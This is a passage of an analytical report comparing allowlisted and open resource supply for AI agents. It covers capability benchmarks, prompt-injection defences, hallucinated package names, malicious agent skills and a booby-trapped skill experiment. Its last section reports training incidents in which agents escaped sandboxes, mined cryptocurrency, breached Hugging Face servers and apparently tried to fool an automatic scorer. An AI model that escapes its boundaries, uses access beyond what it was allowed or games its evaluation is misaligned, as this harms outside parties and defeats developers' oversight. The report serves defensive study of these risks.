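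The gaps are rarely independent, because unusual needs tend to occur together. A routine web project may use five well-known packages that are all on the list, while the job with the obsolete reports may need several that aren't. With 95% coverage, the agent finishes 95% of its tasks if the gaps always fall on the same tasks, and 75% if every gap falls on a different task. The 77% estimate, which assumes independent gaps, is therefore close to the worst case.

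The estimate also assumes that nothing can replace a missing resource. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested this assumption on 89 command-line tasks with a fixed list of 205 approved domains. The standard solutions to 36 of the tasks used a total of 30 outside domains, only nine of which were on the list. The list on its own made only one of the 36 tasks impossible, whereas 30% coverage would have made about 25 impossible if each task had needed one domain with no substitute. The impossible task needed a file available only from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Everything else had an equivalent on an approved site. For example, when the main archive for the statistics language R was out of reach, an agent could get the same packages from another registry.

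Counting only the tasks that a closed world makes impossible understates the loss, because some other tasks take longer and a model that trains in a closed environment may get less realistic practice.

### What restrictions cost coding agents

Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents, each a model paired with its usual software, on every task three times under each of three policies. The loosest policy gave the agent administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. The middle one removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also imposed the domain list, made most of the file system read-only and restricted privileges further. The researchers adapted the domain list from the default for Anthropic's cloud sessions and added nothing to suit the tasks.

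Every agent completed fewer tasks under the strictest policy. The losses ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, although three tries per task are too few to rank the agents. The policy made seven tasks impossible, six of them because they required writing to a protected folder. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The domain list probably caused little of that drop. Removing administrator rights while leaving the network open had already lowered success to 66.9%, and the list, the read-only files and the extra privilege limits together lowered it by only another 1.8 points. The experiment can't isolate the list's effect, which might be larger for an agent that kept its administrator rights. The list is also very open, since it includes PyPI, npm and GitHub, so the result is weak evidence of how much a short list of vetted packages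 would reduce success.

When an agent passed the same task under both the loosest and the strictest policy, the restricted run took 13% more time and 26% more tokens on average. On the 32 tasks where the policy blocked the standard solution but left another route open, the increases were 36% and 70%. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and traced nearly all the extra time and tokens to workarounds, such as building tools from source code. In one of those tasks, which used the Caffe machine-learning software, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled.

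Restricted agents rarely gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, restriction barely changed the share of runs that stopped early, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. This supports the earlier worry that an agent without the right parser will deliver poor tables instead of reporting the problem. But these agents had nobody to ask for help, and one that could request an addition to the list might do better.

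### With and without the web

Measuring what open web access adds is difficult because the answers to many test tasks are online. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes 439 coding runs in which agents based on DeepSeek and Qwen models had network access. In 312 of them, the agent fetched the published fix for the bug it was supposed to solve. Among scored runs, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs. The researchers discarded all pass rates from runs with web access and blocked the network.

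In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, 31% of runs retrieved the original change that the task came from, so its designers cut off the network. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) needed agents to be able to install packages but not find the test data online. Full isolation would have blocked both, so the researchers switched off the search tool and told the agents not to use the internet, which they admit is weaker than enforcing the ban.

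The gap between 96% and 71% therefore overstates how much the web helps with a new problem. Outside a test, though, looking up an existing fix is often the best way to do the job, so a benchmark that forbids it does not measure a real advantage of open access.

*EverydayBench* (2026) compares two degrees of openness by giving Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 everyday online tasks, first with search only and then with full use of a computer, including a browser in which it could sort, filter and change settings. Codex passed 32.0% of the tasks in both conditions, and its average score was 77.4 with search only and 78.4 with full computer use. A comparison of only 25 tasks could easily miss a moderate difference, but the result gives some support to designs that let an agent look things up but not operate websites.

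Extra tools seem to help agents that work by clicking and typing on a screen. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports that adding tools through the Model Context Protocol raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most of the models tested. The researchers supplied those tools, so the result supports having useful tools, whether they come from a closed list or an open search.

### Few tools or many

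Another reason to keep tool lists short, apart from security, is that a model may choose badly from a long one. In *HumanMCP* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the right tool 98.2% of the time from 10 tools and 88.2% from 100. Accuracy fell about as much for two other small models. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) similarly reports a drop of 10 to 16 points when a model is given 100 tools instead of 10, which also uses ten times as many tokens.

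*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found a much smaller effect. It compared giving models only the relevant tools with giving them 128 tools that included the relevant ones. With the larger set, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points when models called tools in the usual way and rose by 5.5 points when they wrote code that called the tools. It fell by 32 points when models had to find the tools in files. Each condition had only 31 test cases, and the surplus tools came from unrelated fields, which makes them easier to rule out than tools with similar names and purposes.

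Long tool lists also take up space in the context window, the text a model can consider at once. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* reports that the descriptions of all the tools at PayPal would fill 70.1% of a 200,000-token window before the user had asked anything.

An agent can avoid most of this by searching for tools when it needs them. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search system that ranked the right tool in the top three of 121 tools 97.1% of the time and cut the tokens used for tool descriptions by 99.6%. Fei and colleagues' search system ranked the right tool first in 90% to 97% of cases on another test set, depending on the model and the size of the collection. Search doesn't always work this well. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), which tested 12 models on 95 daily tasks with 527 tools, reports that finding the right tool was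 the main bottleneck.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Claude Code initially shows the model only some of its 43 tools and lets it search for the rest. By default, Codex does the same with tools from MCP servers. This weakens the case for a closed world as a way to avoid overloading the model, because a model with access to thousands of tools can still see only a short list at a time.

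### SkillsBench

The most detailed evidence on curated resources concerns skills. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. They estimate that all but six would each take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task has a written instruction, the necessary data, a set of curated skills and an automatic pass-or-fail test.

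The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, three times without skills and three times with the curated skills, which the agent had to notice and open itself. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), perhaps because models already know those fields well. In a task that required identifying stations at risk of flooding, agents without skills tried makeshift statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. Agents with the curated skill, which included the standard method and the functions that carry it out, passed 68.5% of the time.

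More guidance was not always better. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills, often because the skill prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed.

In a third condition, tested on three of the combinations, the model wrote its own skills. One session read the task and wrote the skills without solving it, and then a fresh session attempted the task with only those skills. All three did worse than with no skills.

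| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues read a sample of these runs and found that Codex and Gemini CLI had mostly never opened the skills. Some skills that agents did use contained errors stated as fact. One gave the wrong unit, millimetres, for the measurements in a 3D scan, which made the final answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

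*SoK* (2026) reports a smaller gap from an earlier release of the benchmark, where self-written skills scored only 1.3 points below no skills across 86 tasks and seven combinations. The tasks have since changed, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Both results are weak evidence about tools that an agent writes and tests during a job, because the session that wrote the skills had instructions not to solve the task.

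### What SkillsBench implies for curated supply

SkillsBench shows that a good curated library can add a lot of capability, so an agent can still be capable in a closed world. But the 16.6-point gain is a best case. Every task came with suitable skills, as if the approved list covered everything the agent needed. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they took the skills from the top quarter for quality. They selected for usefulness rather than safety, so the benchmark doesn't measure what a security review would exclude.

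SkillsBench also did not let agents search a public collection for skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, using 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and 34,198 skills from public code repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 35.4% of the tasks without skills and 51.2% with the curated skills available. It passed 40.1% when it had to search a collection containing both public and curated skills, and 38.4% when the collection contained only the public ones. Searching the public skills alone therefore added 3.0 points, compared with 15.8 points for providing the curated skills. Two weaker models did slightly worse with publicly available skills than with none.

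As a rough comparison based on these figures, if a company's library has a well-matched skill for a fraction *c* of tasks and nothing useful for the rest, it adds 15.8*c* points on average. That exceeds the 3.0 points from open search once *c* is above 0.19, so a library that covers about a fifth of the tasks would help as much as searching the whole public collection. This holds for one model on tasks that depend heavily on skills, but it suggests that how well a skill fits the task can matter more than how many skills are available.

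Open search did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general set of command-line tasks for which nobody had prepared skills. Skills from the public collection raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4%. The rate reached 65.5% when the agent first tried the task and then rewrote the skills to suit it. An open supply can add several points that a closed library would not on work that no curator has anticipated.

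### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Some security designs restrict an agent's plan instead of its supply of resources. The best-known is CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. One model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program of tool calls. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can block it from being sent anywhere it isn't allowed to go.

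Text the agent reads therefore can't add a step to the program, whether the text was planted or reveals a real need. For example, if the agent opens a report and finds that it needs a parser, it can fetch one only if the program already allows for it.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated workplace, banking, travel and chat settings, with planted attacks that researchers can switch on or off. According to Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL originally lowered the task completion rate by several points. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o also used 2.82 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

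Later measurements are less favourable. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 openly available models, most of them small. Without attacks, the models completed 59.4% of the AgentDojo tasks with no defence and 24.9% under CaMeL. Small models often couldn't write a program that ran, and one failed in 68% of its attempts. CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 16.7% to 0.14%. Under three looser defences, agents completed 35.7% to 43.8% of tasks, but 1.5% to 4.9% of attacks succeeded.

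Stronger models lose less capability in a closed world. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to teams of agents on 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench. The loss averaged 21.6 points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers set no rules about where data could go, so these losses came from fixing the plan in advance. Losses might be larger in a real deployment.

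No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 on Peters-Gill and colleagues' adaptation of AgentDojo, even without CaMeL. A company that added CaMeL to that model would have lost capability for no visible benefit on this test, although the researchers warn that attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model.

Defences that leave the plan open can also make an agent much less capable. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector for planted instructions raised so many false alarms that the share of tasks GPT-4o completed fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. Comparisons are rough because the benchmarks differ, but fixing an agent's plan seems to reduce capability far more than limiting a coding agent to 205 well-chosen domains.

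### Less realistic training

Nobody seems to have measured how much capability a model loses by training in a closed environment. 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, points out that leading models need practice at finding information, operating websites and using software, and that removing such tasks would make training less like the work the models do later. OpenAI's offline copy of the web still provides some of that practice, but a model gets less experience of sites that change, fail or respond to what it does.

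A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on the live web and one on stored pages, and compare them on new tasks on the live web. This would be expensive for a leading model, and training a copy on the live web would bring back the risk that led OpenAI to disconnect its training. Testing a smaller model would be safer, but the result might not hold for larger ones.

### The missing experiment

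No published study appears to compare an allowlist with open acquisition on the same tasks while keeping everything else equal. *Permission Denied* comes closest, but its strictest policy changed file access and privileges as well as network access.

A better experiment would give the same agent the same tasks, sandbox and time limit under three different rules. The agent could install only vetted packages in the first condition, reach any site on a list of approved domains in the second, and acquire whatever it found in the third. In a fourth, it could ask a reviewer to add a missing resource, which would show how much of the loss is only delay.

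The researchers should set the lists of allowed domains before choosing the tasks. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) instead gives each task its own list. This is sensible for preventing leaks, but a list made to fit the task would hide how much capability agents lose when they need something nobody foresaw. The tasks should come from real requests whose answers aren't online. The researchers would also have to block any web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers, because that traffic doesn't pass through the sandbox's proxy.

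Experiments comparing closed-world and open-world agents should record what each agent acquires, since a task that needs nothing new can't show how much capability an agent loses when limited to a list of approved resources. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of a search tool in which an agent worked through 41 turns of one task without using the tool. The author removed the task from the comparison, but warns against making such choices after seeing which side won. Reporting results for all tasks, and separately for those that needed a new resource, would show how much capability a company loses on average and how much it loses when the list matters.

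The experiment would also need to be large. If about 70% of runs succeed, reliably detecting a two-percentage-point difference takes roughly 8,000 independent runs per group, though comparing the same tasks across groups would reduce that number. *Permission Denied* had 267 runs for each agent under each policy. The scoring should also separate runs where the agent reports a missing resource from runs where it hands in a wrong answer.

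## Whether vetting keeps harmful resources out

A company that accepts less capable agents in exchange for safety gets that safety only if vetting catches most harmful resources. Agents make vetting harder because they sometimes request packages that don't exist.

### Package names that models invent

When a language model writes code that relies on a package nobody has published, the install command usually fails harmlessly. But in an attack researchers call slopsquatting, someone notices a nonexistent package name that models repeatedly generate and publishes malware under it for agents to install.

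*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large measurement of invented package names. The researchers gave 16 models programming requests in Python and JavaScript. About half the requests came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names mainly by asking each model which packages the task needed, then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist.

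The rate averaged 21.7% for 13 openly available models and 5.2% for three from OpenAI, with GPT-4 Turbo lowest at 3.59%. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects small open models from 2023 and 2024, which few people would now use to run an agent.

Many of the invented names recurred. The researchers reran 500 requests that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43% of the requests and never came back for 39%. An attacker can find the persistent names by querying the model, although 81% of all the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

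In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist. The open model did about as well as the others. The best of the five did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier, though the comparison is rough because Churilov took the names from the code instead of asking the models for a list. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

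So far, few of these names seem to be traps. Churilov checked the registries in November and found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names over about six months. One of the 25 packages had contained malware and two were empty; Churilov did not inspect the other 22. If registered names come up as often as the rest, about one in 2,000 package references would be to an invented name that somebody has since registered. An early list of the shared names was accidentally public during those months. This did not noticeably increase registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect anything except a large rise.

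Other cases show that people and agents install such packages. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) describes a researcher who registered an empty Python package under a name that AI models often invent. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, some of them probably automated, and a large technology company included it in the installation instructions for its public code. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported a similar weakness in llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide AI models. Researchers found files on 120 domains that referred to names nobody had claimed, and agents inside corporate networks had installed code by following such references.

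Models invent fewer package names when they look things up. The security company TrendAI found that, on 100 tasks, coding agents with web search invented about half as many as models working alone. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small, and reports that retrieving relevant information beforehand reduced the share of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%.

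Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking that a package exists before installing it stops working once an attacker has registered the name. A signature check may also fail, since the attacker can sign the package from their own repository. An allowlist works well against this attack, because a reviewer can't have approved a package that did not yet exist.

### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

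Attackers can also persuade people to install a malicious skill, without waiting for a model to invent a name. In the ClawHavoc campaign, they uploaded many malicious skills to ClawHub, disguised as tools for cryptocurrency wallets, trading and office work. Qu and colleagues report that these skills could steal passwords, browser data, login keys and documents. They put the number of skills at over 1,000 in one passage and at hundreds in another, so the campaign's size is uncertain.

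An individual's audit of ClawHub, published on northecho-dev.pages.dev, confirmed 43 malicious skills and left another 401 marked as suspicious. Twelve of the 43, all posing as security scanners, contacted a server that the security company Bitdefender had linked to ClawHavoc. The 12 came from ten accounts, so banning any one publisher would have removed only a few.

Most other counts come from security companies, which see a lot of malware but also sell protection against it. In February, *From Automation to Infection* (2026) by VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported that the service had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. In November, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported a count by Acronis, which sells backup and security software. These totals probably overlap, and neither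 measures the share of skills that are malicious.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) refers to the service's larger analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, published in October as Part III of its *From Automation to Infection* series. Such a collection is useful for studying how attackers conceal instructions, but it is a poor guide to how common malicious skills are in a marketplace, since people may submit a skill because it looks suspicious.

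The antivirus company ESET comes closer to measuring a rate. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classed roughly 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 (about 1 in 300) as malicious. The rate depends on whether suspicious skills are counted, since there are about eight times as many of them as malicious ones. An audit that Qu and colleagues cite found a security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, but a vulnerability can be an honest mistake.

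Intent can be hard to judge even after a close look. ESET describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to give someone on the local network remote control of the machine. This looked like laboratory testing, but the skills also downloaded scripts that led to the theft of login keys and the installation of a cryptocurrency miner.

In August 2026, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reported a campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's public directory. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills under similar names and at first left them harmless. Once the copies had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions to steal login keys, cloud passwords and other credentials. One family of these skills was installed more than 1.7 million times. That figure counts installs rather than users, and some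 installs may have happened while the skills were still harmless. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users have to delete installed copies themselves.

### AIR's experiment with a fake skill

In June 2026 AIR, the company that later disclosed Plugin4Shell, published an experiment in which it distributed its own skill and then changed what the skill led agents to do. Hoppe (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that two AIR researchers, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, said they had prepared it in less than an hour. The skill, brand-landingpage, was advertised as a way to interview users about their brand and then build them a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool.

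AIR first had to make the skill look trustworthy. It proposed adding the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, according to The Hacker News (2026). The maintainers accepted the proposal after a few days, and the skill then benefited from the collection's popularity. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

The skill's files contained no malicious code. They included instructions for the agent to install Stitch's software by following linked documentation, as many legitimate skills do, but the link led to a site that AIR controlled instead of Google's. At first, visitors to that link reached the genuine documentation. In AIR's tests, scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones that skills.sh uses all marked the skill as safe.

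After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script was harmless by design and only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR used these messages to count about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. A criminal could have used the same access to read files or attack a company's internal systems.

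Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure of 26,000, and AIR used the same report to promote a marketplace of managed skills it was launching. The evidence for the method is better, because Hoppe found the proposal, the maintainers' review and the skill itself in GitHub's public records. The file was still available three months later. In Hoppe's view, an honest author could have written every instruction in it, since only the web address was wrong.

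### The gap between review and use

Security engineers call this weakness a gap between the time of check and the time of use. A review covers a resource only as it was when checked, and the resource can change before the agent uses it. Constantin (2026) notes in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR could rewrite the page at any time after the scan.

An agent can detect changes made to files after review by comparing hashes, but the agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not do this. A company that reviewed and pinned one of the cloned skills while it was harmless would have been safe from the later changes. Pinning would not have stopped AIR's skill, because its files never changed.

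Many skills depend on outside content. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, that drew instructions from unverified sources. These figures are also AIR's own, but if they are roughly right, a ban on outside instructions would exclude many legitimate add-ons. Following each link during the review would only partly help, because AIR's link led to genuine documentation at that point, and ESET has seen skills whose harmful part appears two, three or more stages after installation.

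### What a scanner's errors add up to

Even if resources don't change after review, scanners make mistakes, and false alarms become a large problem when harmful resources are rare. Suppose a hypothetical marketplace has 100,000 resources, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The scanner would miss 10 malicious resources, and its flags would include 90 malicious resources and 4,995 harmless ones.

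| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Fewer than 2% of the flagged resources are malicious. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each flagged resource, finding the 90 malicious ones would take about 2,500 hours. The marketplace could instead reject everything the scanner flags, but it would lose about 55 harmless resources for every malicious one it kept out.

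The scanner still reduces the risk to agents. If an agent installs 200 resources at random without screening, the probability that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Installing only resources that passed the scan lowers this to about 2%. With ESET's rate of 1 in 300 and the same scanner, the figures would be about 49% and 7%. Agents don't choose at random, so the risk also depends on how they choose. Sticking to established resources should lower it, while advertisements and lookalike names raise it.

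Whether the scanner is good enough depends on what the agent can reach. In the example, about 1 in 9,500 of the resources that pass are malicious. If $1 million is at stake, that is very close to the earlier threshold of about 1 in 10,000, where refusing and installing cost the same. If only $1,000 is at stake, installing would make sense even without the scanner.

The 90% figure also overstates detection when an attacker can test a skill before submitting it. If each revised version had an independent 10% chance of passing, 22 attempts would give the attacker a 90% chance of getting at least one version through. The security consultancy Trail of Bits reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that it got malicious test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, mostly with less than an hour's work.

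Stricter scanners would flag more legitimate skills. Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files, for example, include a script that loads extra code into another program to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. Malware often does something similar, and Trail of Bits argues that a scanner can hardly tell the two apart without trusting the explanation that comes with the skill. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which draws on thousands of collected skills, concludes that asking a language model to judge a skill's instructions is not enough.

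### Waiting before installing

Defenders of vetting can reply that a scanner can be combined with other safeguards. One that is easy to add is a waiting period, in which the installer refuses any release less than, say, seven days old. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstructed npm attacks, even a one-day wait would have kept out most of the malicious releases.

A waiting period would have helped against any ClawHavoc skills that somebody reported soon after they appeared. Against the cloned skills, it would have to apply to every new version, because their publishers let them sit and collect downloads before releasing the malicious update. A rule based on the skill's age would have treated them as established. A wait for each version would have delayed the update and given researchers some time to find it.

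Waiting would not have stopped AIR's skill, which had no new version to delay. It may also do little against slopsquatting. Hardly anyone has a reason to install a package with an invented name, so users are unlikely to discover the malware during the wait. Detection would then depend on companies that scan every new upload.

### Scanning again

The Hacker News advises companies to check skills again whenever they change. This would have given scanners another chance to detect the cloned skills, whose new instructions to collect passwords should have been easier to recognise than the harmless originals. Scanning AIR's files again would have produced the same result, so the scanner would also have to check the linked page.

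If a company scans linked pages every 24 hours and an attacker changes one at a random time, the harmful version is online for 12 hours on average before the next scan. The attacker's site could also show the scanner a different page from the one it shows agents. It would be safer to scan the exact copy that the agent is about to read, for example in the proxy that fetches it. The scanner would still have to distinguish a malicious page that tells an agent to install software from genuine documentation, which often gives the same kind of instruction.

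Using several scanners produces more false alarms. If two scanners each had the error rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, together they would miss only one of the 100 malicious resources but raise about 9,700 false alarms. In practice, scanners with the same weakness miss the same malicious resources, as all of those that AIR tested did.

### Short lists that people review

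Trail of Bits recommends against using public marketplaces for sensitive work. It advises companies to keep their own collections of skills, pin the versions and control who can add or update them, and it maintains a public collection of this kind. At half an hour per skill, reviewing 150 skills would take 75 hours, and reviewing ESET's 900,000 would take 450,000 hours.

A short list of approved resources would have kept out malicious packages with invented names, the ClawHavoc skills and the lookalikes on skills.sh, unless reviewers had approved one by mistake.

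AIR's skill is a harder case, since people did review it. The collection that accepted it had only 156 skills, and its maintainers did not notice that the link led to the wrong site. A reviewer who looked up Stitch's real address would have caught the problem. Copying any outside instructions into the skill during the review and removing the link would be more dependable, because the agent would then read what the reviewer read, but somebody would have to update the copy when the documentation changes. Hoppe recommends that people write their own skills, which avoids text from strangers but takes more work.

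### ToolGuardian's two checks

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) proposes first deciding whether to admit a tool, then checking each time the agent calls it whether that call suits the task. A tool that uses the network may be fine for looking up the weather but dangerous once the agent has opened a confidential file.

ToolGuardian collects up to four kinds of evidence for the admission check. It reads the tool's description, records the requests the tool makes to the operating system, runs the tool in a mock environment to see its effects, and analyses the source code. It turns the results into simple facts, such as "this tool can start other programs" or "this tool uses the network". A logic program then applies written rules to the facts. One example rule rejects any tool that can do both. Because the rules are explicit, a person can see why ToolGuardian rejected a tool.

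Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian's admission check on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions that kept the original descriptions and normal functions. It worked best with the first three kinds of evidence, judging 88% of the tools correctly. Its F1 score for rejections, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, was 0.86. These figures are consistent with rejecting six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. Adding source-code analysis exposed more risky behaviour but also made the check block more harmless tools with broad powers.

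The second check classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Some involved combinations of tools, such as one that reads sensitive data followed by one that sends data out. The check performed much worse without its rules about combinations. The tests covered too few tools and scenarios to show much about how ToolGuardian would perform in a marketplace, especially against attackers who had studied its rules.

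The admission check would probably have passed AIR's skill, because a trial run at that point would have led to Google's genuine documentation. It would also have passed the cloned skills while they were harmless. The check during use has a better chance of working in both cases. A rule for web-design tasks could have stopped the agent from running a downloaded script, and a rule about combinations could have stopped the cloned skills from sending out the passwords they collected. Ravindran and Deochake built the system for tools, so to work for skills it would have to cover everything an agent does on a skill's instructions, including shell commands.

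This second check doesn't require the resource to have been recognised as malicious, which makes it closer to a sandbox than to vetting. It works only if outside tools can't tamper with the software that checks each call, which Ravindran and Deochake assume.

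## Whether boundaries hold when the agent wants what lies outside

A sandbox or a program that checks each call also has to withstand the agent it restricts. Since late 2025, several developers have reported agents that got past such boundaries or did damage beyond them. Nearly all of these cases come from training and testing, where developers often switch off safeguards that customers' versions have. News reports tend to call the agents "rogue". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended, rather than a model that has developed malicious goals. Likewise, saying that an agent "wants" something outside the boundary can simply mean that it keeps trying to get it.

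### ROME's outside connection

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an openly available model for coding and other computer work, built by a team linked to Alibaba. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and behaviour that leads to success becomes more likely. Each attempt ran in its own sandbox, with rules about which networks it could reach.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder. When the alerts kept returning, the team compared their times with the training logs and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

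The agent opened a connection that could have let an outside computer control the machine, and it used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The boundary failed because code inside the sandbox could make outgoing connections the team had not meant to allow.

Nobody had prompted the agent to do any of this, and mining doesn't help an agent finish a coding task. We know from the logs that the agent started the mining, but not why. The team responded by creating tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job that seems easier if the agent alters protected system files, and training the model on solutions that avoided those temptations. This should make the agent less likely to test the boundary, but it doesn't strengthen the boundary itself.

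### OpenAI's package store

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which it had trained to be persistent, on ExploitGym. Each of ExploitGym's 898 exercises requires an agent to find and exploit a security flaw. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents had no direct internet access and got packages from an internal store, much like the company mirrors described earlier. But the store had its own internet connection, and flaws in its software let the agents use that connection.

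Many of the agents were probably working on an impossible exercise. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 make up 93% of the ones agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in the store. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Agents looked for another way to pass by searching for material on Hugging Face. They found logins that some of its users had left exposed online and used them, along with other flaws, to get into the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

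OpenAI describes this as an attempt to find the solutions. But after six days of work at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation, roughly 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

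Warning signs had appeared for weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 8 May, an agent in training couldn't open some files its task required and tried to get online through the store. It failed, but other agents succeeded by 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network, and the staff on call decided the run could continue. A week later, the store crashed under the agents' traffic, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it.

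OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it knew about and removed a login that many agents had shared. The new version came online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents were again using it to reach the internet, through a different flaw.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's cloud led its staff to a collection of stolen logins, and a day later they found that Hugging Face had been tracing the same logins.

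OpenAI then removed the package store from its research environment, required microVMs and cut off outgoing traffic while it decided what to restore. It also extended monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations, with staff on call at all hours. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The incident is awkward for supporters of closed-world design because the component that failed was meant to make direct internet access unnecessary. They can answer that a safer store was possible. If staff had filled it by hand and given it no connection of its own, flaws in its software would have been much less useful to the agents. It would also have had to be read-only, or agents could still have left messages in it.

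### A chatbot reached during a search task

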